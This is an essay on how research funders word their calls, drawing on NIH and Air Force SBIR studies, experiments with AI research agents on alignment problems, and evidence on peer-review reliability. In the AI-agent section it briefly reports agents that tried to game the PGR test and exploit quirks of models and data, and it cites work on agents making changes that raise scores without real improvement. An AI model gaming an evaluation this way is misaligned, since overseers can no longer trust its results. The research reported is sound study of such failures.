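Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also gave a price in dollars. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of her science, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. A whole targeted call typically sets aside less than that. (Another figure, an extra $1 million a year, comes from the abstract of a 2018 draft that Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted. Myers left it out of the published abstract.)

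Among the NIH awards Myers examined, those made under targeted calls were only about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, far below a fourfold premium. This is probably because the calls mostly attract researchers who already work near the topic or who can switch to it more easily than their colleagues.

Switching research topics is difficult partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, but much of the difficulty comes from training, taste and professional ties. What happens after an eminent scientist dies supports this. Newcomers to the field write more papers in it, and these are unusually likely to become highly cited. *Toward a more scientific science*, published in 2018, attributes this pattern to intellectual, social and resource barriers that had kept outsiders away. A larger grant could pay for equipment, but it would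 not make a hostile field more welcoming to outsiders.

Part of the price may compensate scientists for working on an unattractive topic, in addition to the work of switching to it. NIH staff told Myers that they write targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and a gap may exist because scientists find the topic dull or risky. Members of Congress also influence the calls by asking for research on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, the virus appeared in an appropriations bill and then in an NIH call, but the call covered a long list of dangerous pathogens. This breadth would have put the call within reach of more scientists.

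### Whether the extra cost pays off

Targeted calls cost a lot per scientist, but Myers concluded that the scientists who pursue them appear to be more productive, which may more than offset the additional cost. The raw averages in his appendix are consistent with this. Applicants to targeted and open calls had nearly identical records beforehand, with about 17 papers each as first or last author. After the funding decision, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 such papers, compared with 9.0 for applicants to open calls. These averages include unsuccessful applicants, so they describe who applies rather than the effect of the funding. Winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals the scientists published in by a similar amount.

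This conclusion is less secure than the finding about switching costs. In the 2018 draft, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same. He also measured output by counting all papers equally, whereas a funder that issues a call presumably values a paper on its topic more than one on something else. If the funder was right about the topic, his measure understates the call's value to that funder.

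Evidence from Sweden raises a different doubt, about whether winning a grant changes what scientists study. Scientists who applied to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research moved toward the topic more than those who didn't apply, but there was no statistically detectable difference in how fast winners and losers moved. The applicants may have been heading that way already, or the work of writing a proposal, finding collaborators and reading the literature may have been enough to change their plans. In the second case, the call also steered applicants the foundation never funded, and comparing winners with losers would miss that effect.

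Myers's winners moved closer to the topic than losers did, but only for a time. He suggested that larger sums might make the change last. He was surprised that hardly any funder pays for the change itself, and he knew of no grant meant to let a scientist refocus her laboratory. Funders expect her to produce papers at once, so she has to pay for the move out of money meant for research. The charity might bring in its resistance-gene expert more cheaply by funding a year of learning to culture persisters than by offering a larger research grant.

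What a funder loses by wording a call too narrowly is a separate matter, and the best evidence on it comes from the military.

### Two kinds of call at the US Air Force

The US government funds research and development at small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. For decades, the Air Force used it to ask for particular technologies. One call read "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Officials worried that some firms had learned to live on such awards without ever producing anything the military used. They also worried about the defense industry as a whole. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that in 1976 the big contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defense, measured by patents weighted for citations. By 2019, they produced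 between 15% and 40% fewer.

In May 2018, the Air Force added a second kind of competition, called Open, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The older, narrow calls continued under the name Conventional. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Two of the evaluators had ties to the military: Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell served the Defense Department as an unpaid special employee in order to do the research.

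The setting suits regression discontinuity well. In both competitions, three government evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. No single evaluator could place a favorite just above the cutoff, and Howell and colleagues found no sign of scores bunching there. They followed 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award, tracking their outcomes up to January 2023.

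| Effect of winning on the firm's chance of | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Later venture capital | About +12 points | No clear effect |
| A later patent | +8.9 points | Lower, on weak evidence |
| A later patent of high originality | +7 points | No clear effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No clear effect | Higher, on weak evidence |

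About 17% of all the firms went on to win a military contract outside SBIR, so a gain of 11 percentage points is large, though its confidence interval is wide. Open awards were about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under Conventional, so the Air Force got more of these outcomes for a third of the money per award. Between 2003 and 2016, before Open existed, winning a Conventional award also had no positive effect, apart from leading to more such awards, so Conventional's later results were not simply due to Open taking its good projects.

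Winning once in the Conventional program made a firm more likely to win again but no more likely to sell anything to the military, which is what officials had feared. About 40% of Conventional applicants in 2019 had won an Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with almost none of the Open applicants in 2020. But the Open program was then only two years old and had recruited many newcomers, so it had not had time to develop its own repeat winners.

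Howell and colleagues think $50,000 and a short report mattered so much because firms used the award to find a military customer for something they were already developing for civilian markets. The Air Force learned about a technology it hadn't known to ask for. The firm could then show investors that a very large buyer was interested. Anduril, a defense start-up founded in 2017, won its first government contract through an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

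Another of their examples suggests a limit to what the award itself does. Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract from the Air Force that September. Two months is too short to develop a rocket. In such a case the award can help a buyer find an existing technology, which is useful but is not the same as producing new research.

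The most direct test of wording uses only Conventional calls, some of which were narrower than others. Howell and colleagues measured each call's breadth by how much its proposals varied in content. On this index, Conventional calls averaged 0.21 and Open calls 0.65. Using data from 2003 onward, they then compared the broadest third of Conventional calls with the rest. Winning under a broader call led to more patents than winning under a narrower one, and to more original and more cited patents. Awards under the narrower calls reduced patenting. There was weaker evidence that broader calls also led to more later military contracts, and no clear difference for venture capital.

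The firms that applied to broader and narrower Conventional calls looked alike on thirteen characteristics, so it is hard to attribute the result of this comparison to Open attracting start-ups. However, the comparison has its own weakness, because the index describes the proposals rather than the text of the call. A call about software might draw more varied proposals than an equally strict call about paint, and inventing something might also be easier in software. Howell and colleagues controlled for 25 narrow classes of technology, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

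### Whether different firms explain the result

Open attracted somewhat different firms. Nearly 10% of its applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2% of Conventional applicants, and more of them came from places such as Silicon Valley. Comparing winners with losers within each program partly accounts for this difference, because Open's losers were the same sort of firm as its winners. But the comparison doesn't rule out that start-ups benefit from an award and older contractors don't, whichever program funds them. If so, the Air Force could have achieved similar results by keeping its narrow calls and advertising them to start-ups in places such as Silicon Valley.

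Howell and colleagues split the firms by age and size and found that young and small ones did not account for the results. The gains in military contracts and original patents came from the older firms. They looked at 507 firms that applied first to a Conventional competition and later to an Open one. For these firms, winning an Open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by almost 11. The effect on venture capital was no longer distinguishable from zero after they added controls. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about differences they could not observe, the gap between the programs in contracts and venture capital would shrink by about half.

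The answer is fairly convincing for contracts and patents, but less so for venture capital. It also concerns firms, while Myers studied scientists. A start-up can offer the Air Force a sensor it is already building for farmers, and may win a huge contract if the idea works. Our microbiologist has no product to adapt and no buyer waiting. The summary in Microeconomic Insights suggests that open calls suit technologies that have separable parts, are cheap for newcomers to work on and have an active civilian market. Few questions in basic biology meet those conditions.

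The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), which represents small technology firms in the program, made the sharpest criticism in response to an earlier draft of the study. It argued that venture capital is not an Air Force goal, and that firms which already have investors tend to get more investment whatever the government does. It also pointed to figures in the draft that seemed to contradict its conclusion. In the Conventional program, 32% of firms later won military contracts outside SBIR, compared with 15% in the Open program.

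These percentages describe the firms in each program, not the effect of an award, so they don't refute the result. The point about earlier investors was a fair criticism of the draft. But in the 2024 version, Howell and colleagues show that firms just above and just below the line were equally likely to have had venture capital before, and that controlling for earlier venture capital barely changes the estimates.

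SBTC had a stronger argument about how to measure success. It wanted to judge the program by Phase III contracts, in which a military office spends money from outside the program on a technology that came out of it. Howell and colleagues counted any later military contract above a certain size, whether or not it concerned the technology the award had paid for. They argue that the firm matters most, since the aim was to bring new firms into defense. But a contract for something else is not evidence that the military adopted the funded idea. SBTC reported that Air Force Phase III contracts fell from $541 million in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2020 to $359 million in the same period of 2021. Those totals combine both programs and include contracts that grew out of awards made years before, so they don't show how well the program worked either.

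SBTC also objected that an open competition with 1,300 entrants doesn't really compare solutions to any one problem, because a drone maker and a software firm are not rivals. A narrow call lets reviewers compare similar proposals with each other, as a special panel does for persister proposals at the NIH.

In 2022, Congress sided with the reformers and required every part of the Defense Department that runs an SBIR program to hold an Open competition each year. By then, the Air Force was aiming to spend 80% of its SBIR funds on Open competitions and 20% on Conventional ones, a ratio that SBTC wanted to reverse.

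### How much of the research stays on topic

Getting researchers to work on a named topic doesn't guarantee that the results will be useful for that topic. In 2019, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published a study that used patents held by drug and biotechnology companies to trace what NIH funding leads to. The NIH may fund areas that are about to flourish anyway, a common problem in such studies, and the economists used the agency's own rules to get around it.

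Review committees score each application, but funding depends on how it ranks within its committee. Whether a given score wins funding therefore depends on how strong the committee's other applications were that round. As a result, some combinations of disease and scientific field get extra money in some years for reasons that have little to do with their promise. The economists checked whether companies later took out more patents building on research in those areas.

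Each additional $10 million in NIH funding led to between two and three more patents. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a disease other than the one the money was for, which makes research harder to steer for a funder that cares about only one disease. If a charity wanted to fight only tuberculosis, and $10 million produced 2.5 patents, half of them about tuberculosis, each relevant patent would cost it $8 million. A government that cares about all diseases would count every patent, so each would cost it $4 million.

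Most of that money went through ordinary open grants at institutes responsible for a disease, so a narrow call might keep more of the work on its topic. HIV is a better test of deliberate targeting, because the NIH has long set aside money for it. Ohid Yaqub and colleagues compared the purpose of HIV grants with the subjects of the resulting papers, and found that a substantial share of the papers were about something else. That makes biological sense, because anyone who studies how the virus destroys immune cells also learns how immune cells work.

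Neither result shows that targeting fails. A paper outside the topic might be a welcome surprise, or the scientist might have used the call to pay for what she wanted to do anyway, and counting papers doesn't show which. Either way, a funder that budgets for a topic should expect a good part of the benefit to go to other topics, and some of what it needs to come from work that others fund.

### Naming a problem and naming a solution

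The two main studies examined targeted calls that have little in common besides having a topic, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Myers found that targeted calls at the NIH may be worth their extra cost. Howell and colleagues found that the Air Force's targeted calls, known as Conventional calls, achieved almost nothing, while its open calls achieved a great deal.

In the NIH calls that Myers studied, the agency asked for research on a problem, such as brain tumors in children or therapies for opioid abuse, and left the approach to the applicants. The Air Force instead asked for specific products, such as an affordable, durable coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Whoever wrote that request had already decided that the answer was a coating, so a firm with a better way to solve the underlying problem had nowhere to propose it.

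For persisters, the first kind of call would ask how to stop infections from coming back after antibiotics. The second would ask for a compound that blocks a particular bacterial toxin. A scientist who works on something else would need effort to switch to either, but only the second call also ignores her local knowledge of which approach is likely to succeed. In the earlier model, a funder who names the problem sets a limit and leaves her free to choose within it, while a funder who names the solution fixes a point on the line without first asking her where the best project lies.

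In earlier work, Howell found strong positive effects from the Energy Department's own SBIR program. Its calls cover subjects such as underground energy technologies or rare earth elements, which are much broader than a coating and much narrower than "anything we might need". Howell and colleagues suggest this breadth as one reason the two departments' results differed so much. Another is that about half of the Energy Department's winners in 2019 had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at Defense. The Energy Department's results, together with those of the less specific Conventional calls, suggest that a funder can keep control of the problem and still get much of the benefit of openness. This is an inference from comparing different agencies and outcomes, because nobody has yet randomly assigned researchers to a broad or a narrow wording of the same problem and compared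 the results.

Sometimes a funder knows the solution it wants. If an aircraft needs a new coating, start-ups with civilian products won't supply one unless somebody asks. Such work may never attract an investor or lead to a patent, so it would count as a failure on most of the outcomes in the Air Force study even if the coating worked. SBTC made a related argument, that some technology exists only because the military pays for it. A narrow specification makes sense if the funder knows both what it needs and roughly how to build it, which is more common when buying equipment than when paying for research.

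The wording of the charity's call affects how much it must pay researchers to change topics. Only a few laboratories have done work close to persisters, but many more researchers could respond to a call for ways to prevent relapse after antibiotic treatment, including immunologists, people who study how drugs penetrate tissue, and the colleague with ten years of work on resistance genes. They could use their own methods instead of learning someone else's, so the charity would need to pay them less to move. But it would have to accept that some of the winning projects have nothing to do with persisters.

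## How much direction AI research agents need

A scientist may want several times as much expected grant money to take up a topic far from her earlier work, but an AI research agent needs little more than new instructions, at least if it can do the work on a computer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner put agents to work on ten separate faults of AI models, such as flattering the user, inventing facts and leaking private information. They used the same briefing template for every fault, which covered the definition of the fault, how scoring worked, which tests made up the score, the existence of a further hidden test, and the rules. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the published methods for that fault and wrote them up as recipes.

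The funder still has to pay for a way to score the new topic. Chen and colleagues needed three to five tests for each fault. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 questions and 25 model answers, and they looked for a model that did badly enough to leave room for improvement. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those prices, paying people to decide how to score a new topic may be its main expense.

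A funder that delegates to AI can worry less about switching costs but has more reason to worry that copies of one model will all favor the same approaches. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas. The AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599 on a scale where higher numbers mean more varied ideas. Ideas from different AI models differed by 0.570 on average, so mixing models would close only about a third of the gap. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this clustering may be built into current models, in which case adding more agents would not fix it.

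The funder therefore has to decide whether to send agents in different directions and how precisely to tell them where to start. Anthropic has tested both choices in two experiments.

### Nine agents on one open problem

The April 2026 experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this problem, researchers let a weak model teach a stronger one and measure how much of the stronger model's ability they can bring out despite the poor teaching. In the main test, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The teacher, a small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labeled the training examples, many of them incorrectly. The student, which had four billion parameters, learned from those labels.

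The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first set a human baseline. Two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, each with its own workspace, access to a shared forum and code store, and a server that returned a PGR for any predictions the agent submitted. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained the student and decided what to try next. After five days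 and 800 hours of agent time, their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with people is uneven. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 110 hours between them, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same test, which some agents also tried to game. But the best method also worked on other tasks. When Wen and colleagues tried it on two new ones, it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

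Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, which was not the top score. A single trial of it is therefore weak evidence about the best method, though Anthropic does concede that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. The agents were highly productive as measured by PGR, but they have not yet been shown to improve a production model.

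### Vague directions, fixed workflows and ready-made ideas

In the run that reached 0.97, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside a model or giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without these directions. That team progressed more slowly and ended at almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.69.

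To see whether the agents were trying different things, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix at each stage:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of agents working in a given family. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, about 1 bit if five work in one family and four in another, and about 3.2 bits if all nine work in different families. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with directions stayed spread out. The prompts created some of that spread at the start, but the agents could read one another's results throughout and could have abandoned their directions.

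Each condition had only one team. The agents within a team shared findings and code, so nine agents are not nine independent trials. Part of the difference between the teams may be luck.

Wen and colleagues also describe what they learned while building the system, though they warn that they had not validated these lessons at full scale. A fixed workflow, in which every agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a small test and then train in full, did worse than no workflow. Agents that could set their own order of work first ran a small experiment to test a doubtful assumption, and trained in full only if the assumption held up.

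Agents did much worse with ready-made ideas than with vague directions. The ideas came from a large pool of specific research proposals that Claude had written in advance. Many were of the same few kinds, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Others sounded well-founded but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

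### Starting from a human researcher's idea

Claude had written those ready-made ideas itself, so they added no outside knowledge. For the August study, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers to supply the ideas. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and wrote 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten faults.

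In a standard run, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to repair one fault in a small model. Each method they tried was limited to about thirty minutes of training on one processor. Each test measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it fell to zero if any one test showed no improvement. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

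The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people never saw a test result and could not revise their proposals, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the human proposals as "one-shot" ideas in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautiously worded version of the paper.

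Chen and colleagues then tested the effect of direction. They started 30 new runs from one human proposal each and compared them with 30 runs, on the same faults, in which the agents chose their own direction. They told the agents given a human idea to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to leave it only if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. The two groups reached similar scores.

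That left open whether a team would benefit from several different human ideas, as the April team seemed to benefit from several directions. Chen and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents shared one idea, and seven whose five agents each received a different one. The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the margin of error.

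The different ideas widened the search at first. Early entropy was 1.9 bits in teams with different ideas and 1.5 bits in teams that shared one. That is roughly the difference between four equally popular families of methods and three. The advantage disappeared within about twenty methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is about the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. So the agents were easy to move to a new topic but did not stay with an assigned approach when their instructions let them leave it.

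The main runs showed the same narrowing. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a technique from the literature, and on power-seeking, 95% used one general type of training. On two faults, though, the agents switched to another type once it scored better. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a process that could produce such narrowing, in which agents keep making the kinds of change that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

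Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety with two extra runs in which an AI judge blocked any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. The judges rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas, and the methods scored as well as or better than those from ordinary runs. In a separate audit that simulated conversations with a user, the new method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Because there was only one run per fault, this shows only that a funder can get less conventional proposals by asking for them, and that they are sometimes good.

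A binding restriction hurt results much more than a starting idea that agents could drop. In another test on flattery, Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that train a model to imitate example answers, and a checker blocked everything else. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when agents could use any technique. The result rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the output of a better-behaved version of itself. These were single runs too, but the differences are large. The restriction resembles the Air Force's narrow calls, which ruled out better solutions before anyone had proposed them.

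### Why the two studies differ

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Seven known faults of AI models |
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Direction given | A different vague hint for each agent | A detailed human proposal, shared or one per agent |
| Literature survey | Not part of the described setup | The same kind for all runs |
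| Shared among agents | Findings and code | Findings, code and a ranking of all methods |
| Comparison | One team against one team | 30 runs against 30, and seven per condition for varied ideas |
| Effect of direction | 0.97, against less than 0.69 without | No detectable difference |

The August study did not test the kind of direction that seemed to help in April. An agent told to think about reweighting the data can look for the best version of that approach, whereas an agent given a complete proposal must first build it, good or bad. This could explain why human ideas brought no gain, but not why they did no harm, when ready-made ideas had done much worse during the development of the April system. It may matter that experienced people wrote the August proposals and that the agents were allowed to abandon them.

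The literature survey probably weakened the August comparison, because agents without a human idea still had published recipes, including some for the particular fault. The experiment therefore tests whether a person needs to set the direction when human ideas are already available in writing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether human ideas help at all. In a test on flattery without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these two figures do.

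The ranking may also have led the August agents to converge, since an agent that saw a rival's method at the top, with its code attached, could easily build on it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that closely connected groups of agents write less varied AI research proposals because they agree too readily. But sharing also has benefits. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and the ranking, the proportion of the gap closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in single runs. The April agents could also copy one another, so whether agents can share work does not by itself explain why the April agents' directions lasted.

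Convergence does harm only if the agents converge on a poor method. The faults that the August study targeted are well known, and the literature offered tested ways to reduce them, so agents may have lost little by all following the literature. On the April problem, methods from earlier papers did badly, so agents could lose more by following their first inclination. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

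Other evidence on the value of variety is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, found that agents using the same model tended to do better if they explored more widely. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar result from MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that breadth of exploration was unrelated to performance. They base this on runs in which variety stayed flat or declined slightly while the score rose. But they plotted the best score so far, which can never fall, so this is weak evidence on whether a more varied team would have done better.

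The newer model may choose better starting points and need less help, but nobody can tell from these experiments because the two models worked on different problems. Luck is also a serious possibility for the April result. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed separate runs of one model on the same task and found that they got stuck at very different scores, each within its own small region of similar solutions. Two teams with identical instructions might therefore have ended with very different results. The finding also somewhat weakens the worry about copies, since separate runs can settle on different solutions even from the same starting point.

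The August result deserves more confidence because it rests on many more runs, but it answers a narrower question. To settle the matter, someone would have to test several teams with vague directions, several with detailed ideas and several with neither, with and without a literature survey, all using the same model. Anthropic has released the code for both studies. Until someone runs that experiment, a funder has good reason to give each agent a different vague direction, because this takes only a sentence per agent and no experiment has shown that it does harm. Paying experts $150 an hour for detailed starting ideas is harder to justify when the problem is well studied.

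### When people have not already chosen the problem

In both studies, people chose the problem and how to score success before any agent started. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most problems in the field are much less tidy. Chen and colleagues think their results support a division of work in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. "No direction" in these experiments therefore means no direction about the method, so even the undirected agents were like researchers answering a funder's targeted call.

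In an independent experiment at Meta, described in *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a more open-ended problem. They asked it to build a benchmark (a set of test problems) that current AI systems would find hard. The agent had to decide what ability to test, write ten problems, supply reference solutions and set the grading rules. Other models then attempted the problems, and the agent revised them over ten rounds. Because an agent could make a test hard by making it impossible, an AI judge also checked whether each version was valid, correct, feasible and useful.

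Li and colleagues varied how much a person told the agent beforehand. In one condition, the agent received only general rules and chose the subject itself. In another, a person stated the aim in a single sentence. In the most detailed, a person wrote a full specification and selected the source material. In one of the benchmarks, models had to judge whether an author's reply to a reviewer answers the criticism. The table shows three models' scores on it, with lower scores meaning a harder test.

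| Model taking the test | No direction | One sentence | Detailed direction and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, which also built the test | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Nemotron, not used to revise it | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, tested only at the end | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction helped little, while detailed direction made the benchmark hard enough to roughly halve the first two models' scores. The benefit was smaller on another benchmark, which tested whether models avoid research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version built with one sentence of direction and 84.4 on the version built with detailed direction. Li and colleagues made two copies of a third project after five rounds, and the copy that received further human advice produced a harder test than the copy that continued without it.

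Detailed direction seemed to help at Meta, whereas at Anthropic vague hints seemed to help and detailed ideas added nothing. These results may be compatible, because the direction at Meta settled what to measure and what evidence to use, which Anthropic's researchers had settled for all their agents through the score. Unlike the failed workflow in April, it did not prescribe the order of work. Human direction may therefore matter most for whatever the funder has not yet specified, though the Meta study is limited evidence for this. Its agent worked without direction in only one run, on a subject it chose itself, so the subject differed as well as the amount of advice. The detailed instructions also came with selected sources, and either could have produced the gain.

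The direction might also come from another AI system. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes Glia, in which one agent writes and tests the code while a supervising agent reads its output, asks questions and points it toward neglected approaches. The supervisor cannot see the code and does not propose specific algorithms. Its guidance is similar to the vague direction in the April experiment, but continues throughout the work. But if both agents use the same model, as they did in Glia's main evaluation, they may neglect the same approaches.

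Evidence from outside machine learning is thin. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating ideas for new products, mostly with the older model GPT-4o. When separate sessions of the model each produced one idea, variety dropped sharply. Giving the model different personas and practical constraints increased variety. When a person identified the problem and the AI proposed the solution, the ideas were more varied than under any other strategy except people working without AI. That supports letting people choose the problems, but the measure was how much the ideas differed from one another, not how good they were. Product ideas also take minutes to write, and the study did not involve the long laboratory work that testing a research idea can require.

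## Choosing among proposals by peer review

Funders usually receive more good proposals than they can pay for. At the NIH, about three scientists first read the microbiologist's persister proposal and score it from 1, the best, to 9. The study section sets aside proposals with no realistic chance of funding, discusses the others and scores them again. The NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, where lower is better. It then funds proposals in order of score until the year's money runs out (Boston University, *Does Peer Review Really Work?*). The cutoff, called the payline, is seldom above the 20th percentile and has been around the 10th at some institutes (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*).

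Peer review selects proposals well only if the scores help predict what a project will achieve, and if a second panel would rank the proposals in roughly the same order.

### How well scores predict results

Li and Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), tracked the papers, citations and patents from more than 130,000 R01 grants, the NIH's standard research grant, awarded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Big names or big ideas*. The relationship held after they controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that a grant with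 a score 10 points worse was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Li and Agha had included grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile, which would have no chance of funding today. Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since those are the proposals a modern panel has to choose between. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 334 produced no citations.

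The two results are compatible. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a poor one but have much more trouble ranking the strong ones.

I think the 1% figure makes the scores look more useless than they are, though. Citation counts vary enormously, so a score can be a bad guide to any single grant and still matter across a thousand of them. In Fang and colleagues' own regression, each percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. Grants at the 5th percentile would therefore collect about 96 more citations on average than grants at the 15th, when the median grant had about 128. Some of that slope may be spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines tightened, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. (An earlier analysis of the data found that the year of the award did not affect the relationship.)

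Both studies also include only funded proposals, so no reanalysis of their data can show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. The poorly scored grants in Li and Agha's data are unusual, since an official must have had some reason to fund them despite their scores. If those reasons were good, these grants did better than typical proposals with the same scores would have, and the scores look less informative than they are.

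### How far reviewers agree

A panel's choice can't be much better than chance if its members' scores are mostly noise. Researchers measure how noisy scores are with inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance. A reliability of 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

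*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement among the reviewers and concluded that the outcome depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. Critics of peer review have cited this result as proof that funding decisions are arbitrary.

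However, all 25 applications had won funding, either at the first attempt or after one revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied to the study in *When zero may not be zero*. They showed that a sample of only funded applications will often produce an estimate of zero reliability even when reviewers agree reasonably well across all applications. Using scores from the full range of submissions to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they estimated reliabilities above 0.6.

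To see how strong this effect is, suppose that reviewers' errors have three times the variance of real quality. One reviewer's reliability is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance within the best fifth of proposals is only 22% of its variance in the whole pool. Reliability within that fifth is therefore 0.22/(0.22 + 3), or about 0.07, even though the reviewers' errors are the same size as before.

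The most extensive recent evidence is from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. The reliability of one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviewers helps, by an amount that the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer and *n* is the number of reviewers. If three reviewers each have a reliability of 0.25, the average of their scores has a reliability of 0.5. The Norwegian funders used between three and five reviewers per proposal and reached 0.50 to 0.65. The three smaller funders would have needed 8, 9 and 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

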